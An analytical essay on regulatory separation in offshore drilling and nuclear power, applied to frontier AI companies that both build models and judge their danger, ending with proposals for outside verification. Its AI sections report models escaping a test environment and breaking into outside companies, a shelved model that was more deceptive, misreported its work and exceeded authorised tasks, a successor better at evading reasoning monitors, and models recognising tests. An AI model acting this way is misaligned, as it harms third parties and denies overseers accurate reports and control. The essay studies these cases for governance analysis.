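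Structural separation mainly provides independence, but Rusco had more evidence about expertise. Between 2004 and 2008, turnover among MMS inspectors in four district offices ranged from 27% to 44%, partly because oil companies paid much better. He warned that no reorganisation would work unless the department's leaders also acted on the many recommendations they had already received.

His testimony is also relevant to Honigsberg's comparison with drilling on land, where the Bureau of Land Management did not collect the oil royalties. GAO had reported in 2005 that the bureau neglected environmental inspections because managers moved staff to processing drilling permits. This suggests that demand for permits can take staff away from inspections even when revenue collection is separate from oversight.

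In its 2012 review, GAO described how the department had prepared to separate leasing from safety. A task force of more than 65 employees found 49 ways the two new bureaus would depend on each other. Sixteen needed a new policy. For example, staff in both bureaus needed access to information about drilling permits. The department paid a consultant about $7 million to help, and it wrote formal agreements on how the bureaus would cooperate.

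At first, not much changed for the staff. The bureaus shared a building in New Orleans, where an official expected people to "walk down the hall" to settle problems. Officials said the split would not significantly change how they worked. The Congressional Research Service's *Department of the Interior (DOI) Reorganization of Ocean Energy Programs* reports that the major disruptions some companies had feared did not occur. That finding fits Carrigan's later description of the reform as largely symbolic better than his earlier worry about delays. Reviews of drilling plans and permits did take longer, but GAO attributed this to the new safety and environmental requirements.

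The reorganisation was too recent for GAO to judge whether it had improved oversight. But GAO found that the department's database lacked correction dates for about half of the violations inspectors had identified since 2000, so managers could not easily tell whether companies had fixed them.

Four years later, GAO's *Oil and Gas Management* (2016) was more critical. BSEE still investigated accidents under policies from before Deepwater Horizon. These policies did not require investigators to plan their work or check the quality of their evidence. BSEE also had no criteria for choosing between a warning, a fine and other penalties, so companies could not predict how it would respond to a violation.

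The separate safety bureau had also undone one of its own internal protections. After the spill, investigators worried that the old agency had put oil and gas development before the environment, so BSEE made its regional environmental staff report to a national office instead of to the regional directors. In February 2015, less than four years after BSEE was created and under the same administration, it put them back under the regional directors. GAO reviewed the bureau's planning documents and could find no clear reason for the change.

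GAO's *Oil and Gas Management* (2017) describes BSEE's failed attempt to direct inspections to the most dangerous platforms. The law requires at least one inspection of every offshore facility each year, and BSEE wanted to add longer inspections where the risk was highest. It commissioned a mathematical model from Argonne National Laboratory that ranked platforms by size, recent violations and recent accidents. The model left out bankruptcy and changes of owner, although experienced regional staff thought that companies in those situations often spent less on maintenance.

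Three of the first five platforms BSEE chose were not producing any oil or gas. Officials called the first inspection a failure, and the second took 500 to 600 hours of staff time, compared with about 100 for an ordinary inspection of a deepwater platform. Staff in the Gulf had tested their own risk-based method in 2009, under MMS, and their managers had recommended using it immediately. The officials in Washington who designed the new programme barely consulted the Gulf staff.

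GAO blamed weak leadership. It also found that staff in Washington and the regions didn't trust each other, partly because the reorganisation had created a new headquarters with few relationships in the field. Separation had therefore made one of BSEE's problems a little worse. GAO had put the department's management of oil and gas on its list of high-risk government programmes in 2011 and taken the reorganisation off that list in 2013. It put offshore oversight back on in February 2017.

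The Interior Department disputed these findings and said it had involved regional staff. BSEE had meanwhile commissioned its own review, at a cost of about $450,000, from the National Academy of Public Administration, which advises government agencies. The reviewers examined the bureau's rules, organisation, staffing, budget and relations with other agencies.

*Differing views on BSEE performance* (Bailey, 2017) reports that the academy was much more positive. It thought BSEE had strengthened its inspections and permitting, filled gaps in its regulations and nearly met its recruitment goals. It also wanted the bureau to remain separate. But it found that BSEE and BOEM still depended on each other and could use a better process for settling disagreements. It recommended moving the inspection of offshore wind projects from BOEM to BSEE, and warned that inspection fees were too low to support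 the bureau.

GAO noted that the academy had been told to cooperate with BSEE's leaders, concentrate on headquarters and rely more on documents than on detailed interviews. A review set up that way was unlikely to uncover the complaints from regional staff. The academy's view that BSEE worked as a separate bureau still deserves some weight, because GAO hadn't called for merging it with BOEM either. Most of the problems GAO found were management failures, which could occur in a separate agency or a combined one.

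### Order 3451

Interior Secretary Burgum's order gives the Marine Minerals Administration (MMA) all the functions, staff and powers of BOEM and BSEE. One director now oversees leasing, environmental reviews, drilling permits, inspections and penalties, and reports to the assistant secretary who previously supervised both bureaus. Existing regulations stay in force. ONRR, the revenue office, remains under a different assistant secretary because Burgum accepts that collecting money from drilling could conflict with regulating it.

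Burgum's main argument is efficiency. Two bureaus meant two sets of executives, administrators and computer systems for what he calls a common mission. They already shared offices in Louisiana, California, Alaska and the Washington area. He also points to the scale of the work: nearly 2,000 active leases, about 1,300 structures and more than 12,000 inspections a year. He argues that a single agency could assign its experts more flexibly and consider safety at every stage, from the lease to the removal of old platforms.

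Some of this is plausible, since the 49 connections that the task force found in 2011 are good evidence that the bureaus needed each other. But the saving on computer systems may be smaller than Burgum suggests, because GAO reported in 2012 that BSEE managed information technology for both bureaus to avoid paying twice. Burgum also wants the merger to advance the administration's policy of "energy dominance", so he expects the combined agency to serve a promotional goal as well as save money.

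Burgum argues that the department can pursue efficiency because the safety rules adopted since 2010 are firmly in place. This argument gives too little weight to enforcement. A rule on blowout preventers is of little use if the agency lacks the time or will to inspect them. The Interior Department's *Transition to the Marine Minerals Administration* promises "no regulatory rollbacks" from the merger, but the department can still change the rules through the usual process.

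The order took effect immediately, but the bureaus' existing leaders keep their authority until the new director takes over. The director has nine months, until 10 April 2027, to settle the MMA's structure, including who has authority over enforcement. The director must also expand and modernise inspections and, within a year, report to the Secretary on that work.

### Whether the companies were to blame

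Burgum defends reuniting leasing and safety by claiming that reviews of Deepwater Horizon found its root causes were mainly "operational failures by companies and operators", not deficiencies in how MMS was organised. The National Commission blamed the blowout itself on the companies' mistakes, and MMS had no say in many of them. If Burgum means only that better government organisation might not have prevented this blowout, his argument is reasonable.

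But the Commission also called the root causes systemic and warned that such a disaster could recur unless both industry practice and government policy changed. Burgum's summary leaves this out, along with the Commission's criticism of MMS's combined duties and its advice to separate them.

His argument would also excuse almost any regulator. Companies run the rigs, so a company's mistake will nearly always be the direct cause of an accident, but regulators exist to prevent or catch such mistakes. The hasty approval of Macondo's deep cement plug was a failure inside MMS, even if better training might have helped more than reorganising the agency.

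Carrigan's argument that leasing and safety staff gain from working together is a better defence of the merger, because it doesn't play down MMS's failures. But on his account an administration's priorities would shape the new agency, so anyone who accepts his argument should also worry about an administration that strongly favours drilling.

Burgum has combined safety oversight with leasing but kept it separate from revenue collection. This is also odd, because the Macondo record gave more reason to worry about combining safety with leasing than with revenue collection.

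### Reactions and staff cuts

Oil companies mostly wanted better coordination. When the department announced the merger in April 2026, it said the change would speed up permits for offshore drilling, according to AP. Erik Milito, president of the National Ocean Industries Association, argued that two overlapping agencies could cause inconsistencies and delays.

Environmental groups thought the merger would bring back the old problems. Miyoko Sakashita of the Center for Biological Diversity called it "yet another handout to the oil industry". In NRDC's *Interior Department Plans to Recombine Offshore Agencies Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster*, Taryn Kiekow Heimer accuses the administration of weakening the well control rule at the same time. She also objects to the name Marine Minerals Administration, because the agency is responsible for offshore wind too. If the administration does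 weaken the rule, it will be hard to tell whether the weaker rule or the merger caused any later rise in accidents, just as it is hard to separate the effects of the 2010–2011 reforms.

Northey and Stevenson (2026), in *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*, report that Democratic Senators Martin Heinrich and Alex Padilla and Representatives Jared Huffman and Luz Rivas asked GAO on 8 July to investigate the reorganization. The four lawmakers feared that the department was "collapsing the firewall" between development and safety, and asked why it was cutting staff while giving the new agency more to do, including leasing the seabed for critical minerals. GAO said it was still deciding whether to investigate. Burgum signed the order two days later.

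The administration had proposed to cut the combined staff of BOEM and BSEE by 20%. A House spending bill would cut BOEM's funding by 20% and BSEE's by 11%. Burgum told Congress in May that he wanted "more inspectors", and that the department was moving communications, computing and personnel staff into a central office. If most of the cuts are in those jobs, inspections may not suffer. But inspectors also depend on engineers and lawyers, and the bureaus could easily lose experienced people in a merger. Brian warned in 2010 that a shortage of staff could cripple the new bureaus, and that warning applies equally to a combined one.

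People who know the old system disagree about the merger. The lead investigator for the National Commission called it "exceedingly reckless". Walter Cruickshank, a longtime offshore regulator, thought the new agency could still focus on safety if the department designed it well. In his view, much will depend on how the MMA's director arranges enforcement before the April deadline. For example, a chief inspector would be more independent if they could stop a well without the leasing staff's agreement.

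### An order can undo an order

Salazar divided MMS within a month of the explosion, whereas Congress took 16 months to create the NRC after Nixon proposed a separate nuclear regulator. Salazar could move quickly because he acted by order, but this also let Burgum reverse the decision without a vote in Congress. Burgum signed his order 98 days after announcing the merger.

Reuniting the NRC with the Energy Department would be much harder. A president would need a majority in the House and probably 60 votes in the Senate, and opponents could demand hearings and amendments. Congress might still agree, but its members would have to defend their votes in public. The merger of BOEM and BSEE did not require a vote in Congress. Senator Jeff Merkley, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee that funds the Interior Department, accused Burgum of breaking the law, but only by failing to notify Congress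 in advance.

If separating two offices turns out to cause delays without making anyone safer, a Secretary should be able to reverse the separation by order, without waiting years for Congress. But a Secretary can also reverse it without showing that it was a mistake. Burgum's order cites no accident rates for the years of separation and none of GAO's reviews of BSEE.

A law gives a regulator only partial protection, and the NRC's commissioners have probably lost their protection against dismissal. BSEE had even less protection, because a Secretary who disliked its decisions could abolish it. This gives a director reason to avoid serious disagreements with the Secretary, even if nobody has proposed a merger.

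Congress never put Salazar's arrangement into law. ONRR, the part that remains, also began with a secretarial order, so a future Secretary could move revenue collection into the MMA as easily as Burgum reunited the other two agencies.

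## Whether the comparison holds for companies that build AI and judge its danger

The argument for applying the energy record to AI has three premises and a conclusion.

1. A body that gains from an activity tends to underestimate its danger.
2. In nuclear power and offshore drilling, separation reduced that bias.
3. Frontier developers gain from AI and also judge how dangerous their models are.
4. Someone other than the developer should therefore do the judging.

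Frontier developers both build AI and judge its danger. But they are companies, whereas the AEC and MMS were government agencies that oversaw companies, and this difference changes what the argument for separating the two roles can support.

### How a developer sets its own limits

Before releasing a model, a frontier developer tests whether the model has reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the developer has said it must add stronger safeguards or stop. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, tracks three kinds of ability: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. It covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

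Each kind of ability has two thresholds. A model at the High threshold could significantly increase an existing risk, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended computer systems. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases such a model. A model at the Critical threshold could create a new kind of threat, for example by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI needs safeguards during the development of such a model too, and it promised to halt development until it had specified them.

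OpenAI runs automated tests on each new model and also considers slower evidence, such as experts' attempts to misuse it. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the decision about whether a model has crossed a threshold depends on both test scores and "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The company says it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out. A group of senior employees, the Safety Advisory Group, then recommends safeguards. The company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees them.

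OpenAI wrote the *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. Both require a developer to explain how it manages catastrophic risks, but OpenAI still decides how much remaining risk is acceptable.

In 2026 OpenAI applied its highest threshold, Critical, for the first time. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, says that its GPT-6 Astra model had reached that level in cybersecurity. OpenAI released the model that month with stronger safeguards. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were reaching thresholds that largely dated from 2023.

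OpenAI said its new safeguards were tougher, and it was candid in declaring its own model dangerous. But it had also set the threshold, found that its model had crossed it, chosen the safeguards that would let work continue and judged them good enough. The AEC had similar freedom in 1971, when it adopted cooling criteria that every reactor running or awaiting a licence could meet.

### Whether gain distorts the judgment

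The energy record supports the claim that promoters tend to underestimate danger, but there are exceptions. In 1973, for example, the AEC tightened its cooling rule after most manufacturers had asked for a weaker one.

Like the AEC's leaders, a developer also has selfish reasons to be careful, because a disaster could ruin it. But a company can't lose more than it is worth. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue that the harm from a reactor accident or an AI system could exceed what any industry could pay in compensation. A developer therefore has too little financial reason to guard against the worst outcomes.

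Bias could also affect the result long before anyone decides whether to release the model. The company's employees choose which tests to run, how hard to push the model and how much safety margin to leave. An honest employee who hopes the model will pass might settle each doubt slightly in its favour, and no single choice would look wrong.

The evidence that separation reduced such bias is weaker. The NRC still let concern for an owner's finances delay the shutdown of Davis-Besse, and the offshore accident figures can't isolate the effect of splitting MMS. A more defensible premise is that separation removed one official reason to favour the industry and made favouritism harder to justify.

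Both energy reforms also replaced one government reviewer with another, so they don't show how much safer an industry becomes when it gets its first reviewer, which is closer to the situation in AI.

### The developer as operator

An AI company is in the position of the utilities that wanted to build the Fermi reactor, or of BP at the Macondo well, because it runs the hazardous activity. In energy, a separate public body had to approve that activity, even when that body had a dual mandate.

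Operators assessed their own risks before and after both splits, which changed who reviewed the assessments. Under the AEC, utilities and reactor manufacturers calculated how a plant would behave in an accident, and they still do under the NRC. BP wrote its own spill plan and sent it to MMS, and drilling companies later sent theirs to BSEE. Even a safety case starts with the operator's own account of the risks.

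| Task | Nuclear plants under the AEC | Nuclear plants under the NRC | OpenAI's models in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the safety standard | AEC | NRC | OpenAI |
| Make the first assessment | Utility and manufacturer | Utility and manufacturer | OpenAI |
| Review the assessment | AEC staff and outside advisers | NRC staff and outside advisers | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group |
| Approve or refuse | AEC | NRC | OpenAI's leaders |

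If "someone other than the developer should do the judging" means that developers should stop assessing their own models, it goes further than either energy reform did. The energy record better supports having someone with no stake in the model review the developer's assessment, with the power to refuse approval. The United States has no such reviewer for AI that it could split in two, so it would have to create one.

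In this respect, AI companies face less outside control than the Fermi project did in 1956. The AEC wanted that reactor built, but the companies behind it still needed the agency's permission.

The comparison with the AEC still holds to some extent because OpenAI also sets the standard and grants the approval, which utilities left to the government. One possible remedy is to separate this work from development inside the company, and OpenAI has partly done so. Its Safety Advisory Group resembles the AEC's regulatory staff after 1961, who still answered to commissioners responsible for both promotion and regulation.

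OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that the Safety Advisory Group's advice goes to the company's leaders "for final decisions". Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that the group's chair at the time had worked at OpenAI for five years, and that the group's leaders serve one-year terms. Insiders understand the models well, and rotation may bring in new ideas. But a chair who will soon return to another job in the company has some reason not to make enemies there.

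### Who draws the nuclear comparison, and who rejects it

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. Many cover the invention of the atomic bomb, strategy between rival powers, or treaties and international agencies. A newer group covers domestic safety rules and treats the NRC, among other regulators, as a possible template. One proposal from this group would require developers to show that certain risks stay below thresholds fixed in advance. This would keep the developer in the operator's role, because the developer would have to make the case for its own model.

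Hatz does not discuss the break-up of the AEC. The work she reviews is more about what a nuclear regulator does than about how the United States came to have a separate one.

Critics of the analogy point out that AI has uses throughout the economy, that software is much harder to detect than uranium, and that private companies lead its development. They add that people disagree about how dangerous AI is, whereas the destruction of Hiroshima left little doubt about the danger of the bomb. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when two technologies differ greatly, because it can provide concepts, help people avoid past mistakes and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss.

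The argument for separation requires the cases to be similar only in whether a reviewer's interests affect the review. How easily anyone can detect software is irrelevant to that. The critics' most relevant point is the role of private companies, which puts the developer in the operator's position.

Kierans and colleagues accept that nuclear weapons are a poor comparison and use nuclear power stations instead. Of the four industries they examine, they call nuclear energy "the most direct parallel" to frontier AI. They compare a reactor meltdown to an AI system escaping human control, but concede that the causes and likelihood of an AI catastrophe are less clear. They also treat the developer as an operator, responsible for harm others cause with its systems if its security was inadequate.

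Kierans and colleagues also draw a warning from Japan, where the people responsible for nuclear safety before the Fukushima accident could follow formal procedures while overlooking what researchers have called "uncomfortable knowledge". A new AI regulator could fail in the same way if it mainly checked that developers had filed the right documents.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes OpenAI calling safety cases for AI an "aspirational north star". OpenAI doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity. The company benefits if people expect less of it, but the difficulty it describes is real.

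Offshore drilling, which neither Hatz nor Kierans and colleagues discuss, is in some ways a closer match to AI than the industries they do discuss, because MMS also depended on companies' expertise while the technology was changing quickly.

### Why the case may be stronger for AI

An AEC commissioner who approved a reactor didn't share in the utility's profits, whereas many OpenAI employees own shares in the company whose models they test. In November 2026 OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

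Rivalry adds to the pressure. An American utility usually had a local monopoly, so its customers couldn't leave if the AEC delayed a plant. An AI company's customers can switch much more easily. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) writes that after OpenAI cancelled a release, users promised to move to Anthropic, its main rival. He also thinks companies trailing the leaders have huge incentives to ignore safety concerns.

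OpenAI's leaders partly agree. Late in 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers adopt common capability thresholds. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that they wanted to keep careful companies from losing ground to careless ones. OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models in September, and said this had hurt its competitive position. It did not know at the time whether other companies applied comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The proposal left open who would enforce the thresholds.

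A company that wants to build a power reactor in the United States needs a licence, but no federal law requires a licence to train or release an AI model. An AI developer that waits for better evidence does so by choice, and its rivals can go ahead without it.

AI models can also do harm before anyone buys them, whereas a half-built reactor can't melt down because it has no fuel. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Kierans and colleagues note that companies may use their most advanced models internally for long periods, where regulators can't see them. A review done only just before a model's release could therefore come too late to prevent harm.

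### Why outside review may be harder for AI

Most of the relevant expertise is inside the companies. An AI regulator would start without anything comparable to the national laboratories or the NRC's research office, and would have to hire from the companies it oversaw. It would also need their cooperation to study unreleased models.

An outside reviewer could check how well a system like OpenAI's new monitoring system works only if the company gave the reviewer access to it. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the system inspects activity inside the model each time it produces a token, a small piece of text, and passes suspicious cases to automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model this way adds 20% to the computing power needed to run it.

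Nobody has settled how to measure the danger either. In 1972 experts disagreed about whether the AEC's computer codes were accurate, but they were arguing about temperature, which can be measured. For its common thresholds, OpenAI suggested starting with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the scores are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures because the company calculates them with its own internal code.

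Unlike nuclear equipment, some AI models also recognise when someone is testing them. OpenAI found more signs of this awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to the safety report it published with its GPT-6.2 models in November 2026, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. A model that behaves well because it has recognised a test might behave differently in ordinary use, so an independent reviewer could get a misleading result even from an honest test.

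Poor measurements make outside review less reliable, but they also make a disinterested reviewer more important, because the reviewer has to rely more on judgment.

Speed is the most practical difficulty. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, planned an update for October and released another in November. Even the 18 months President Trump gave the NRC to decide on new reactors would be too long for an AI model, which might be out of date before the review ended. Licensing AI models the way the NRC licenses reactors would therefore either stop frequent releases or become a formality.

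### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decision about its October update is an example of a developer judging itself. On 28 September 2026, a day before its developer conference, the company confirmed that it would not release the model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In internal tests, it was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and sometimes misreported what it had done. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that it also went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back.

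OpenAI set the standard that the model failed to meet. The faults were in how the model behaved, not in the abilities for which the *Preparedness Framework* has thresholds. Jain told *The Wall Street Journal* that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. The newspaper did not name them, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, so readers couldn't tell how far the model had fallen short.

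OpenAI publishes a description of how its models should behave, called the Model Spec. When it updated this document in October, it said its current models did not yet fully live up to it (CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*). OpenAI can therefore release a model that falls short of the published ideal, and it decides how close the model has to come.

OpenAI also ran the tests it cited. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, had tested GPT-6 Astra, the version already on the market. On the day OpenAI confirmed its decision, the institute reported that the model had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The institute had no power to take the model off the market.

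Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI's leaders decide whether to release a model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet "our safety standards". It adds that the company's safety findings "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the Safety and Security Committee. The word "may" leaves it unclear whether either body considered this model.

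If the leaders had wanted to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the Safety and Security Committee could have objected. OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* describes it as an independent board committee chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Together with the full board, it can delay a release until OpenAI resolves safety concerns, according to Quartz. The committee now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, so it has more independence than an employee does. But the foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, so it too gains when the company does well.

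No American agency had to approve the release. The European Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model that poses serious risks, but the developer doesn't need the Commission's permission to release it.

### How much one refusal proves

OpenAI had commercial reasons to release GPT-6.1 Astra but didn't. This is good evidence against the cynical view that a developer will never give up a release for safety. It also suggests the company's safety staff had some influence. OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks in August, and said its stricter security rules caused significant costs and delays.

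However, a single refusal is weak evidence of how often a developer would refuse. Suppose an impartial developer would hold back 90% of the models that ought to be held back, and a biased one 60%. An observer who at first thinks the two equally likely, and then sees the developer hold back one such model, should put the chance that it is impartial at 60%. Five such decisions in a row would raise that to 88%, but only if the observer also knew about any unsafe models the developer had released. The public hears about the refusals a company announces but has no list of the doubtful models it approved.

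Jackson credits OpenAI with taking its duty seriously and denies that the announcement was merely a publicity stunt, partly because investors had been reacting badly to news about AI safety. He still thinks it "negligent and naive" to leave such decisions to private companies.

The decision also hurt OpenAI less than it might have. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before, and said others would follow soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. Customers who stayed still had recent models. OpenAI kept the underlying model for future versions, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out less than two months later.

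GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as intended. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work and, in some tests, better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it reported poorly on its work. GPT-6.2 Astra may have been much better at this than GPT-6.1 Astra, or OpenAI may have accepted a similar fault because the release mattered more by then. OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing the problem, but outsiders would need the results for GPT-6.1 Astra to tell which explanation is right.

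OpenAI also had some commercial reason to be cautious. Customers don't want an AI system that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it has done, so these faults made GPT-6.1 Astra a worse product as well as a more dangerous one. A harder test of the company's judgment would be a model that worked well for customers but could also help someone make a biological weapon. Withholding it would mean disappointing customers who had seen nothing wrong with it in order to protect people who might never know they had been in danger.

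## Who could judge AI danger instead of the developer

Various bodies could check a developer's safety claims, from a committee of the company's own board to a government agency. To judge how independent such a body would be, it helps to ask who appoints it, who pays it, what it may see, whether it can stop a release, and who can abolish it. The last question is easy to overlook, but its answer determined what happened to BSEE.

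### Judges the company chooses

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and the board committee above it already judge the danger of the company's models. Internal groups like these can see all the company's information without a dispute over trade secrets, and can act within hours if a test goes badly. The main objection is that the company appoints their members, pays them and can usually dissolve the groups.

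Anthropic has tried to reduce this dependence. As the company described it in 2023, its Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose a majority of the board, and the trustees have no financial stake in the company. But a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, adds an outside check on the developer. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of control. The company monitors its models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an external auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent board committee receives both sets of findings. The accord is voluntary and, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), fits on a single page. It doesn't set up a common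 auditor or specify a testing method.

The accord's advantage is speed, since six rival companies accepted outside auditors without waiting for Congress. But almost any auditor would satisfy it. Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that it doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same promise with reviews of very different quality. She is right about this gap, though her own firm sells AI audits and would probably gain from stricter qualifications.

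On 3 December, officials from the administration's AI task force met the six companies to set dates. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. They committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim to" have their board committees meet by that date.

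These dates mean the auditors may start work a month before there are minimum standards to audit against. They could use their own criteria or help the companies write the standards. Desai warns that a firm that helped design a company's controls may not judge them objectively.

Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the commitment in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match it. These evaluators would resemble the NRC's resident inspectors and could watch a model during training, long before a review at release.

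Two incidents in July 2026 support the idea. After OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier. *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) argues that no independent institution would have discovered these incidents if the companies had kept quiet. An evaluator with access to the companies' records might have discovered them.

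A resident inspector has access by law, while an embedded evaluator needs the company's permission. The company could end the arrangement or restrict what the evaluator sees when the findings became embarrassing, which gives evaluators some reason to soften their criticism.

### A body run by the industry

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a Frontier AI Standards Body that AI companies would pay for. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy explain in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that companies would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first and would become a condition of releasing a model in the United States once the process had been shown to work.

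Hassabis's model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. The brokers pay for it, but most firms that sell securities to the public have to belong, and FINRA can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its decisions.

The nuclear industry has its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which utilities founded in 1979 after Three Mile Island. Its teams, which include engineers borrowed from other utilities, visit each plant about every two years and rate it. Joseph Rees describes in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) how INPO shared the ratings with the industry's chief executives at a private meeting, so the head of a badly run plant had to face his peers. The title refers to the utilities' belief that an accident at one plant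 could ruin them all.

Peer pressure had little effect on the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania until a public regulator acted. INPO had criticised the plant for years when the NRC shut it down in March 1987 because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a severe letter, and the company's top executives soon left.

An industry body can pay experts well and update its tests quickly, and companies may tell it things they would hide from a government. But FINRA and INPO each have a public agency behind them that can punish a company for ignoring them, and the body Hassabis proposes would start without one. AI developers also compete for the same customers, unlike most utilities in the 1980s, so they have less reason to help each other improve and more reason to use a safety review against a rival.

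Nguyen and colleagues worry about who would control the standards. FINRA's public governors have to outnumber its industry representatives, but critics say that even public members can drift from public priorities as their own interests change. The three writers therefore want to divide the work. Only funders outside the industry would pay for defining "safe". Companies would pay for shared testing tools, and institutions with a record of public service would run the evaluations. Companies would also commit money and access together for several years, so that they couldn't quietly withdraw either.

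This applies structural separation inside the new system and addresses a problem that public members on a board can't solve alone. It would take longer to build than a single industry body. In July, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan based on FINRA. The September accord created no such body, although the companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

### Licensed private verifiers

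Another approach is for the government to license private judges and for each developer to hire one. California legislators proposed early versions in 2025. As first drafted, SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, but a certified developer would have had a defence against some lawsuits over harm. The more modest AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors, with rules for their conduct and a way to report misconduct.

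The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would make verification compulsory for the largest developers. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, the requirement would apply to developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending, measured over three years.

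The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains the bill as introduced, which would work as follows.

1. The Commerce Department licenses verifiers that have adequate methods and have shown their independence from the AI industry.
2. The developer hires one and gives it the unredacted records, staff and systems it reasonably needs.
3. At least every six months, the verifier reports on whether the developer's safeguards are adequate. It sends the report to the developer and the department at the same time.
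4. The developer has 14 days to describe how it will fix any problems, and the verifier has another seven to judge whether the fixes are enough.
5. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

Under this bill, the developer and officials would receive the verifier's report at the same time, so the developer would have no chance to soften it before officials read it. Under the AEC, by contrast, reactor developers saw the reports on emergency cooling before publication.

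The verifier couldn't stop a release, but the Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90 days. The Secretary could renew a final order only after a new finding. Breaking an order could cost a developer up to $10 million a day.

Freedman and Hadfield argue that the bill would create a profession of AI safety experts outside the developers. Insurers could then use verifiers' findings to price the risk of a catastrophe, which they can't easily do now. Freedman heads Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes this kind of verification. Fathom (2026) adds that competing verifiers could improve their methods faster than Congress could rewrite a law. But it wants the government to be able to order repairs earlier, before a catastrophe is imminent.

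In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) objects that oversight would begin too late without records made at the time of each decision. Without them, a verifier who arrives months after a test may have to rely on people's memories of why they accepted the result.

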